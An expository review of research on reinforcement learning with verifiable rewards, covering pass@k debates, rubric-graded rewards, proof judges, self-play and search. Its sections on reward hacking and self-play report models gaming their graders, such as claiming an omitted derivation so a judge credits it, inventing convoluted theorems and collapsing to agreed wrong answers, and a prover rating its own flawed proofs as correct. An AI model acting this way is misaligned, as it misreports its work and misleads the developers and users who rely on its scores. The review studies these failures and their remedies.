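Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. They gave both versions many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam.

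The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the starting model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56%, because the model now usually fails the second problem even with 256 attempts.

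Hundreds of attempts give a model many chances to guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for 25 schoolbook problems that the starting model had rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes all its tests is nearly impossible. They also tested a model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. It beat its starting model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect when training expands a model's ability.

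This design can show what particular training runs did to particular models, but it cannot support the researchers' stronger conclusion that all reinforcement learning is bounded by the starting model. Many of the runs used standard mathematics problems that pretraining text already covers well. The researchers also found that the trained model's answers were probable under the starting model, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

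The best-known reply is ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues describe it as training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, with measures to keep its answers varied. By their account, it found solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites ProRL's claim that the trained model stays ahead of the starting model even with many attempts. ProRL is good evidence that short runs on familiar problems don't settle the matter. However, it changed the length of training, the range of tasks and the algorithm together, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered. Its model was also small, and a small model has more left to learn than a large one.

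Neither experiment controlled what the models had seen in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) controlled this by pretraining models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Later reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of that length but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost always failed.

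Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that new abilities appear at the "edge of competence", on tasks that are difficult but still within reach. They chose all the pretraining data, so they can confidently identify what caused the improvement, but they cannot say where the edge lies for a large model trained on much of the internet. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models combine known string operations in longer sequences. It also states that artificial tasks isolate causes but do not replace real benchmarks.

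In 2026, Chen and colleagues tracked individual ordinary mathematics problems through training. A 7-billion-parameter model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others, so the total it could solve fell. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. The experiment with all-wrong groups is better evidence of a gain, because it raised the total.

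Their explanation is that most training goes to problems the model can already solve. By the end, groups with seven or eight right answers out of eight had 64% of the training weight, up from 16%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly attributes the losses to problems where right solutions are rare, because the model may settle on a wrong approach before it samples a right one.

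A method that concentrated updates on unsolved problems largely prevented the losses. On the 2025 AIME it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, though that is a difference of three problems out of 30. Its pass@1 was also lower than GRPO's on at least three of the four benchmarks.

Research on models' internal representations gives some support to the view that RLVR mainly improves reliability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers models produced but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. Those representations are only one narrow kind of internal information, and a model could learn new ways to combine steps without changing them.

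On balance, Yue and colleagues described standard training well, but the claim that the starting model sets a fixed limit has not held up. Reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves when the training problems are hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough that the model sometimes succeeds. How much this happens in frontier models is unknown, because the leading closed developers do not release their pretrained models for outsiders to compare. For a user who cannot check a thousand answers, a large enough gain in reliability amounts to a new capability, so the distinction between the two matters less to that user than the dispute suggests.

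### How much a model learns from each attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning extracts very little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, the next token carries about 2.8 bits of information that the model failed to predict, so 10,000 tokens of text carry about 28,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write a chain of 10,000 tokens and receive only a verdict of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. The verdict carries 0.81 bits on average if the model succeeds in 25% of attempts, and about 0.01 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand.

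The ratio of feedback to tokens gets worse as tasks get longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* estimated that training on mathematics and code took 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and that the tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million. A single verdict at the end of such a task would have to guide millions of choices.

One counterargument is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in ordinary text concerns names, dates and turns of phrase, while a reward relates directly to what the developer wants to improve. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supports this argument. According to Khatri and colleagues, its reinforcement learning used 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute, yet this kind of training produced some of the largest gains in reasoning of that period.

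Another reply is that feedback on each step may be less necessary than it seems. According to Interconnects, researchers once considered rewards for intermediate steps the most promising way to improve mathematics and code, but simpler rewards for the final answer prevailed. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites a proof that, in some settings, learning from final answers is no harder than learning from feedback on the steps, up to a factor polynomial in the answer's length. That rules out an exponential increase in difficulty, but a polynomial factor can still be enormous for a million-token answer.

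Developers can also choose problems that the model solves about half the time, because checking those answers gives the most information. This works only while such problems exist. Interconnects leans towards pessimism about tasks that take hours or days, partly because a model cannot repeat them thousands of times in parallel as it can a mathematics problem. At the time, developers seemed to train models on the shorter tasks that make up a long job, rather than on the outcome of the whole job.

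Ord's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how much compute reinforcement learning needs than as a claim about the limits of what models can learn. It also helps explain the pattern in the pass@k experiments. Ten million attempts at one bit each carry at most 1.25 megabytes, which is far too little to teach a model a new field from nothing but may be plenty to change which of its existing methods it uses and when.

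### Transfer to other tasks

If a model learns a general method, such as checking its work, it should also improve on problems it wasn't trained on. Encouragingly, the model that Khatri and colleagues trained kept improving on the AIME as well as on its own held-out problems. With small batches, though, progress on outside benchmarks stalled while the held-out score was still rising. These results are all from mathematics, so they don't show whether the benefit extends to other subjects.

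In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) tested whether a model would keep using a good method when the task became harder. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. After training, the model worked backwards through the function in 85% of its answers and reached about 90% accuracy, even on functions it had not seen. On three of the four harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time. It often tried one possible input after another until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy fell to 6% where inputs and outputs differed in length.

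The model had learned to work backwards in training, without cheating, but had not learned to use the method more widely. When half the training problems were changed to use functions for which each output had only one possible input, the model worked backwards nearly twice as often on the harder sets, with much better accuracy. This was unexpected, because the new problems were less like the test problems and not clearly harder. One artificial task cannot show how common the failure is, but it does show that a model can have it and still score highly on new problems of the training type.

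Transfer is weaker where a task needs skills that training did not cover. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that had practised combinations of operations on data structures still performed well when the structures changed shape. They improved only modestly on structures with several dimensions and on the same tasks presented as everyday stories, such as booking clinic appointments. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a new type of story only if pretraining had included some stories of that type, with about 1% of the pretraining data being enough and 0.1% too little.

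Training can also damage other abilities. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, it lost the ability to solve many easier ones. Making half of the problems easier largely prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hard ones.

There is less evidence from real fields outside mathematics and programming. Pang and Wang cite studies in which training on mathematics and code improved general reasoning, and others in which training on games and puzzles improved scores on reasoning benchmarks. However, Epoch AI found no acceleration on the programming benchmark WeirdML. If its explanation is right, the gains from recent reinforcement learning did not carry over even to programming under unfamiliar conditions. Transfer between related tasks does occur, but it is too uneven to replace training on the tasks that matter, many of which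 have no answer key.

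## Rewards and tasks where no answer key exists

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in a fraction of a second, but no program can check a research plan. The real test is to carry the plan out, which may take months, and a good plan may still fail through bad luck. A company can't try two strategies under identical conditions, and two good editors may disagree about an essay. Scale AI, which supplies training data, calls this difference "verification asymmetry" in its talk *New Frontier of AI*, which contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions.

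To train a model on such tasks, a developer needs a substitute for the answer key. It must be practical to apply to every attempt, and hard enough to fool that the model learns to do the task rather than to exploit weaknesses in the grading.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a checklist for one particular question. A second model, the judge, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each item. If item j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, then

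reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose a question about chest pain has one item of each kind. An answer that advises emergency care (essential) and avoids false reassurance (the common mistake), but misses the other two items, scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. The rest of the training step is the same as for mathematics, where the answer key is a rubric with one item.

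In one of their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
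| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. The method therefore works best where someone has already written a good answer, which limits its use on open research questions.

With larger training sets of about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science, rubrics beat the plain 1-to-10 mark by a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond figure is more trustworthy because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

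*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to research plans. A model extracted from each of a set of published papers a research goal and a rubric of ten features that a valid plan must have. A 30-billion-parameter model then wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. The copy could grade the plans usefully because it had the rubric, which the model writing them did not. It credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.

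Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans, and preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals. On medical papers and recent preprints, the relative gains were 12% to 22%, as scored by a jury of leading models. The expert comparison is good evidence that the gains were not limited to scores from the judge used in training. But nobody carried out the plans, so we know only that experts usually preferred them.

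### Reward hacking

Suppose a rubric asks for a derivation. The model leaves it out but writes that its answer contains a complete derivation, and the judge gives it the point. The training algorithm then makes such claims more probable, although the answer is no better. This is reward hacking, and *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports this behaviour. Late in one training run, every answer received full marks in 41.2% of the groups of eight, so the model could learn nothing from the rubric in those groups.

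Optimising harder against a fixed grader can make answers worse. Imagine a grader that gives one point for every relevant claim, true or false. The model knows six facts for certain, and its further guesses are right a third of the time. For the reader, each true claim adds 1 to the answer's quality and each false one subtracts 2. Score and quality rise together as the model lists the six facts it knows. After that, each guess adds 1 to the score but changes the quality by 1/3 − 4/3, or −1, on average. An answer with ten claims therefore scores 10 but has an average quality of 2. Training against this grader improves answers until the model lists everything it knows, but further training makes them worse by teaching it to guess.

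Gao and colleagues observed this turning point in a 2023 training experiment, which *RubricArmor* (2026) cites. When they optimised against a learned reward model beyond a certain point, the score from a more reliable reward model fell.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gains from training with rubrics hold up under an independent grader. The researchers, at Scale AI, included some who had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

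With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the share of newly credited items that all three panel members rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge had often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern of exploitation.

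The stronger judge removed most of this problem but exposed a second one. The panel of three models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions when grading with rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when comparing the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out.

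This result is limited because the panel members are models too and may share blind spots, and each configuration had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues also added up item scores, whereas the best version of *Rubrics as Rewards* had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Still, the reversal is too large to dismiss, and it means that a higher rubric score alone is poor evidence of a better answer.

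Goel and colleagues noticed early on that their plans were getting much longer, so they penalised any final plan above a strict length limit. This penalty and the general guidelines may be why human experts preferred their trained model, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Remedies for hacking

The best-measured remedy is a better judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B gave credit wrongly about one-seventh as many times as GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But it costs much more to run, and training calls the judge a very large number of times.

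Another remedy is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were for the same model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. A measure based on this difference followed the panel's score closely in every run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of it, while the weak judge's score kept rising to the end or nearly so. Developers can use the measure to decide when to stop, without needing a panel. They can't use it to find faults in the rubric, because the panel's score used the same rubric.

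Other proposals change the rubric or how the judge applies it:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model never trains on the same checklist twice. It measures hacking as the growing gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family.
- *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.
- *OPD Before RL* describes a stricter judge that must quote the lines of the answer that support each content item.
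- Scale AI claims that rubrics updated during training, by comparing the model's own outputs, work better than fixed ones written by people and reduce hacking.

Checkable answers are useful even when most training tasks don't have them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

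### A judge trained on proofs

Proofs fall between tasks with an answer key and tasks without one. A program can check a proof only if it is written in a formal language, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument is valid. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a mistake, so a developer can train a model to look for mistakes in proofs, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

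They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a model write candidate solutions. Mathematicians graded a sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A judge model then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. Its reward was

1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|.

This reward has a loophole, because the judge can correctly give a bad proof a 0 while listing faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the judge's reports too, and trained a second judge on those grades to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's score, so made-up faults now lowered the reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. Both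 quality figures came from the second judge, however, not from an independent grader.

The next step was to train a model to write proofs. It had to follow each proof with its own assessment of the proof's faults, and its reward was

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × assessment score,

where the assessment score is high if the model predicts the judge's grade and describes real faults. A worthless proof that the model claims is perfect earns 0, and the same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found errors.

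As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and the judge needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the judge many times on each new proof and had the second judge check any faults it reported. A proof received a low grade if enough reports of serious faults passed this check, and a 1 if no run found a genuine fault. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek says its grades agreed well with those of experts in spot checks.

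Mathematicians graded the final results, which makes them much stronger evidence than scores from the trained judge. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The contest scores therefore depend on heavy inference compute as well as training, and don't show how much the judge contributed. The contests also took place before DeepSeek released the model, so some solutions may have been in its training text.

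DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a trained judge can guide learning where no answer key exists, at least for a time. But it depended on experts being able to agree on the first grades and on a second reader being able to confirm faults. A reader can find a proof's mistakes from the proof alone, while a business strategy may fail because of a competitor's decision that the plan doesn't mention.

### Problems a model sets itself

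A developer may also run out of problems of the right difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model invent programming tasks and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then predicts the output, finds an input that gives a known output, or reconstructs the program from examples. Python checks the answers, so the tasks need no human answer key.

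To control difficulty, the software has the model attempt each new task several times. The reward for inventing the task is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but it is zero if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved seven times earns 0.125. This pushes the model towards inventing tasks it can only just solve.

Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average over mathematics and programming benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks were programs. The average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues report beating the best comparable model trained on human problems by 1.8 points, but that model had started from a general model rather than a coding one. Starting from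 the same general model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8, compared with 48.6 for training on 57,000 human problems, so tasks the model made itself were nearly as good as human ones. Training the model to invent better tasks contributed only 1.4 points of the gain.

Later systems extended the method to tool use and, in *Dr. Zero* (2026), to information search. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) controls difficulty more directly. It discards problems that the model solves in none or all of eight attempts, then draws half of its training problems from the hardest that remain.

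Improvement tends to stop because models can hack the reward for inventing problems too. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. A second copy of the model invented easier versions of the theorems the first couldn't yet prove. In long runs, the second copy learned to write convoluted statements, often several claims joined by "or", that were suitably difficult but taught little. More than 80% of the invented theorems eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the real ones.

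To fix this, they added a third copy, the guide, which scores each invented theorem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved one. The reward for inventing a theorem is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. From fitted curves, the researchers estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it, a small gain given that they treat differences below 1.1% with caution. The full method's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's. Without the guide or any link to unsolved theorems, inventing problems worked no better than ordinary training.

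Collapse, in which the model loses abilities it started with, is worse than a plateau. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the output of Python programs that the models had written. Accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% when a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, it fell below 1%, even when Python supplied the right answers, because the training set filled with programs whose output varied from run to run.

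With the filter, the model reached 67% even when it was rewarded only for agreement among its 16 answers. Without the filter, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earns a perfect score for agreement. In a simpler language where every program has one definite output, rewards based on the true answer prevented collapse without a filter, but the model still didn't improve. Clean tasks therefore matter at least as much as accurate rewards, and identifying such tasks in Python requires an outside program.

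*R-Diverse* (2026) adds that self-made problems can look varied while exercising the same few skills. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a loop in which a model writes both questions and answers can't add information on its own. Python and Lean supply information from outside the loop. For a research plan, a judge would have to supply it, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that the judge's competence limits what such rewards can teach. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their answers imperfectly. Their experiment couldn't test this, since Lean checked every proof.

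## Search over many lines of reasoning

A verifier can also choose among a trained model's attempts at the same problem. More elaborate methods score unfinished attempts, combine several attempts or revise the best ones over many rounds. Nearly all of these methods depend on how well a program or another model can judge the attempts.

### Voting and selection

Majority voting is the simplest method and needs no verifier. The model writes, say, 40 separate chains of thought, and the software keeps the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

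A vote amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. On a question with two plausible answers, a vote over 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time if the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, but only 2% of the time if the model gives it 40% of the time. Voting also needs short answers that can match each other, so it doesn't work for proofs or essays.

Best-of-n selection replaces the vote with a verifier, which scores each of n complete attempts. The attempt with the highest score becomes the answer. A right answer that appears only once can be selected, but only if the verifier scores it above all the wrong ones.

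Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right. A hundred attempts contain at least one right answer about 63% of the time, because 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On average, the hundred attempts include 1 right answer and 99 wrong ones, of which the verifier accepts 0.9 and 4.95. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

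0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95) = 15%.

More attempts don't raise the share of accepted answers that are right. Ten thousand attempts would produce about 585 accepted answers, of which 90, still 15%, would be right. For half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept at most 0.9% of the wrong ones. For 99% to be right, it could accept only about one wrong answer in 11,000.

Checking each answer twice would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 15% to 77% if the verifier's mistakes on the two readings were independent. They usually aren't, because a verifier that misses an error once is likely to miss it again. If half of the wrongly accepted answers contain an error that the verifier never notices, further readings can't raise the share above 27%.

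Experiments show the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues increased a small Llama 3 model's attempts at each competition mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 83% to 98%, but the best method of choosing an answer without the answer key was right on only 41.4% of problems, up from 40.5%. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI chose answers with a verifier, a model trained to judge whether a solution is correct, and found that accuracy fell beyond about 400 attempts per problem. They suggest that a larger set of attempts is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier rates highly.

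### Tree search over partial reasoning

Best-of-n spends as much compute on an attempt that goes wrong in its first line as on a good one. Tree search scores partial solutions instead, so that it can concentrate on the promising ones. The best-known version is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind used in its Go program AlphaGo. Starting from the problem, the software moves down a tree of partial solutions, each time taking the branch with the highest

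Q + c P √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of what the search has found below that branch, and P is the probability the model gives the step. N counts visits to the current point, n counts visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours plausible branches with few visits. When the software reaches the edge of the tree, the model proposes new steps and a value model estimates how likely they are to lead to a right answer. The software uses that estimate to update Q along the whole path. Weak branches remain in the tree but get few further visits.

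DeepSeek tried this method while developing R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) lists it among the unsuccessful attempts and gives two reasons. The first is the number of possibilities. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, while a language model chooses from 100,000 tokens or more, so there are about 10^15 possible sequences of ten moves and about 10^50 of ten tokens. The researchers had the model divide its reasoning into marked steps and limited how far the search could expand each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions.

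The second reason is that a good value model is hard to train. It guides every step, so its errors compound. DeepSeek found that search could improve answers when it already had a trained value model. But it reported that it could not get repeated training to work as AlphaGo's successors had, with search producing better answers and both the value model and the model that writes the answers training on them. This is a narrower failure than people often suggest.

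Others got the cycle to work under easier conditions. In *rStar-Math* (2025), published the same month, Guan, Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft had a model write Python code with each step of its reasoning and discarded steps whose code failed to run. They also trained their scoring model only to rank steps that had led to right answers above steps that had led to wrong ones, rather than to estimate an exact value for each step. After four rounds of search and training, a 7-billion-parameter model using search scored 90.0% on a standard mathematics benchmark, compared with 58.8% for the original model without search.

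Another way around the problem is to build the tree from whole answers. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), by Inoue, Misaki, Imajuku and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes software that repeatedly chooses between starting a new answer and revising an earlier one. It solved 27.5% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with 23% for the same number of independent attempts. These methods overcome parts of DeepSeek's difficulty, but there is no public evidence that tree search over ordinary text beats plain reinforcement learning at the scale of a frontier model.

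### Merging parallel reasoning

In the methods described so far, two attempts that each contain half of a solution both count as failures. A model that reads several attempts and writes a new one can combine the halves. DeepSeekMath-V2 did something similar when it revised its best proofs over many rounds.

A model can also divide the work before any attempt is complete. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to start several parallel chains of thought, each working on its own part of the problem. Each chain returns a short result to the main chain, and the software drops the rest of its text. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for the final answer, to teach the model when to divide a problem and what to pass back.

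On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the parallel model solved 80.1% of the puzzles with 20,000 tokens in total, while a model with a single chain solved 66.6%. At an equal waiting time of about five seconds, the scores were 75.2% and 57.3%. Many claims for search lack a fair comparison at equal compute like this one. However, Countdown suits the method unusually well because the possible combinations divide into separate groups. Much less of a long argument can be done in parallel when each step depends on the last.

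### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions and improves it over thousands of rounds. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues applied it to computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which runs and scores each program. In each round, the software selects some of the programs found so far and gives them to a language model, which proposes changes to the code. The evaluator then tests the new program, using quick tests first to discard obvious failures. A database keeps high-scoring programs and also some that differ from them, which helps prevent the search from narrowing to one idea too early.

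AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Results got worse when every proposal had to start from the original program, which is good evidence that building on earlier improvements matters as well as the number of attempts.

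The method needs a score that takes little compute to calculate, so it suits searches for an efficient program or a dense packing of spheres. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, and no single object could settle them.

### Formal proof as the verifier

A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean cuts the false acceptance rate in the earlier calculation from 5% to almost zero. Nearly every accepted proof is then correct, whether the model succeeds once in 100 attempts or once in a million, so the developer can search as widely as the budget allows.

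DeepMind's AlphaProof used this kind of search to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. A separate system solved the geometry problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's method.

Lean represents an unfinished proof as a list of goals left to prove. AlphaProof's neural network proposes tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on n", and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Lean immediately rejects invalid tactics and applies valid ones, which produces new goals. The tree search explores branches more when they seem close to completion. If a tactic splits a goal into two cases, the branch succeeds only when the search has proved both.

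Searching for proofs in Lean avoids many of the problems that made DeepSeek's search fail. A tactic is a larger and more meaningful unit than a token, Lean checks every step, and completed proofs can be used to check the value estimates. For training, the researchers used a language model to translate about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from its successes. Inaccurate translations did little harm because they were still valid problems to practise on. For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each problem and trained on them for two to three days.

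By mid-2025, research groups were moving from AlphaZero-style tree search to teaching language models to write Lean code directly, with feedback from the checker as they write, according to Justin Asher in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025).

Lean depends on a small program called the kernel, which checks each inference. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that the kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The software around the kernel needs protection too, because a search for anything the checker accepts may find a loophole before it finds a proof. Epoch AI's benchmark uses a checker called Comparator, which rejects a submission if it changes the statement, redefines a term in it, adds an axiom or bypasses the kernel.

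Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, which an AI system disproved under one definition of density and proved under a second. A third version remains open. Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that were already in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

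Requiring formal proof also excludes much correct work, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to produce a proof that the checker accepts. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The alternative is to have experts check proofs in ordinary language. The second round of the First Proof challenge needed 30 referees to review 39 such proofs.

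### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to the model (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The best-known claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

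The level of checking varies widely. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warns that results without one may contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the group did not endorse the proofs. The group also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

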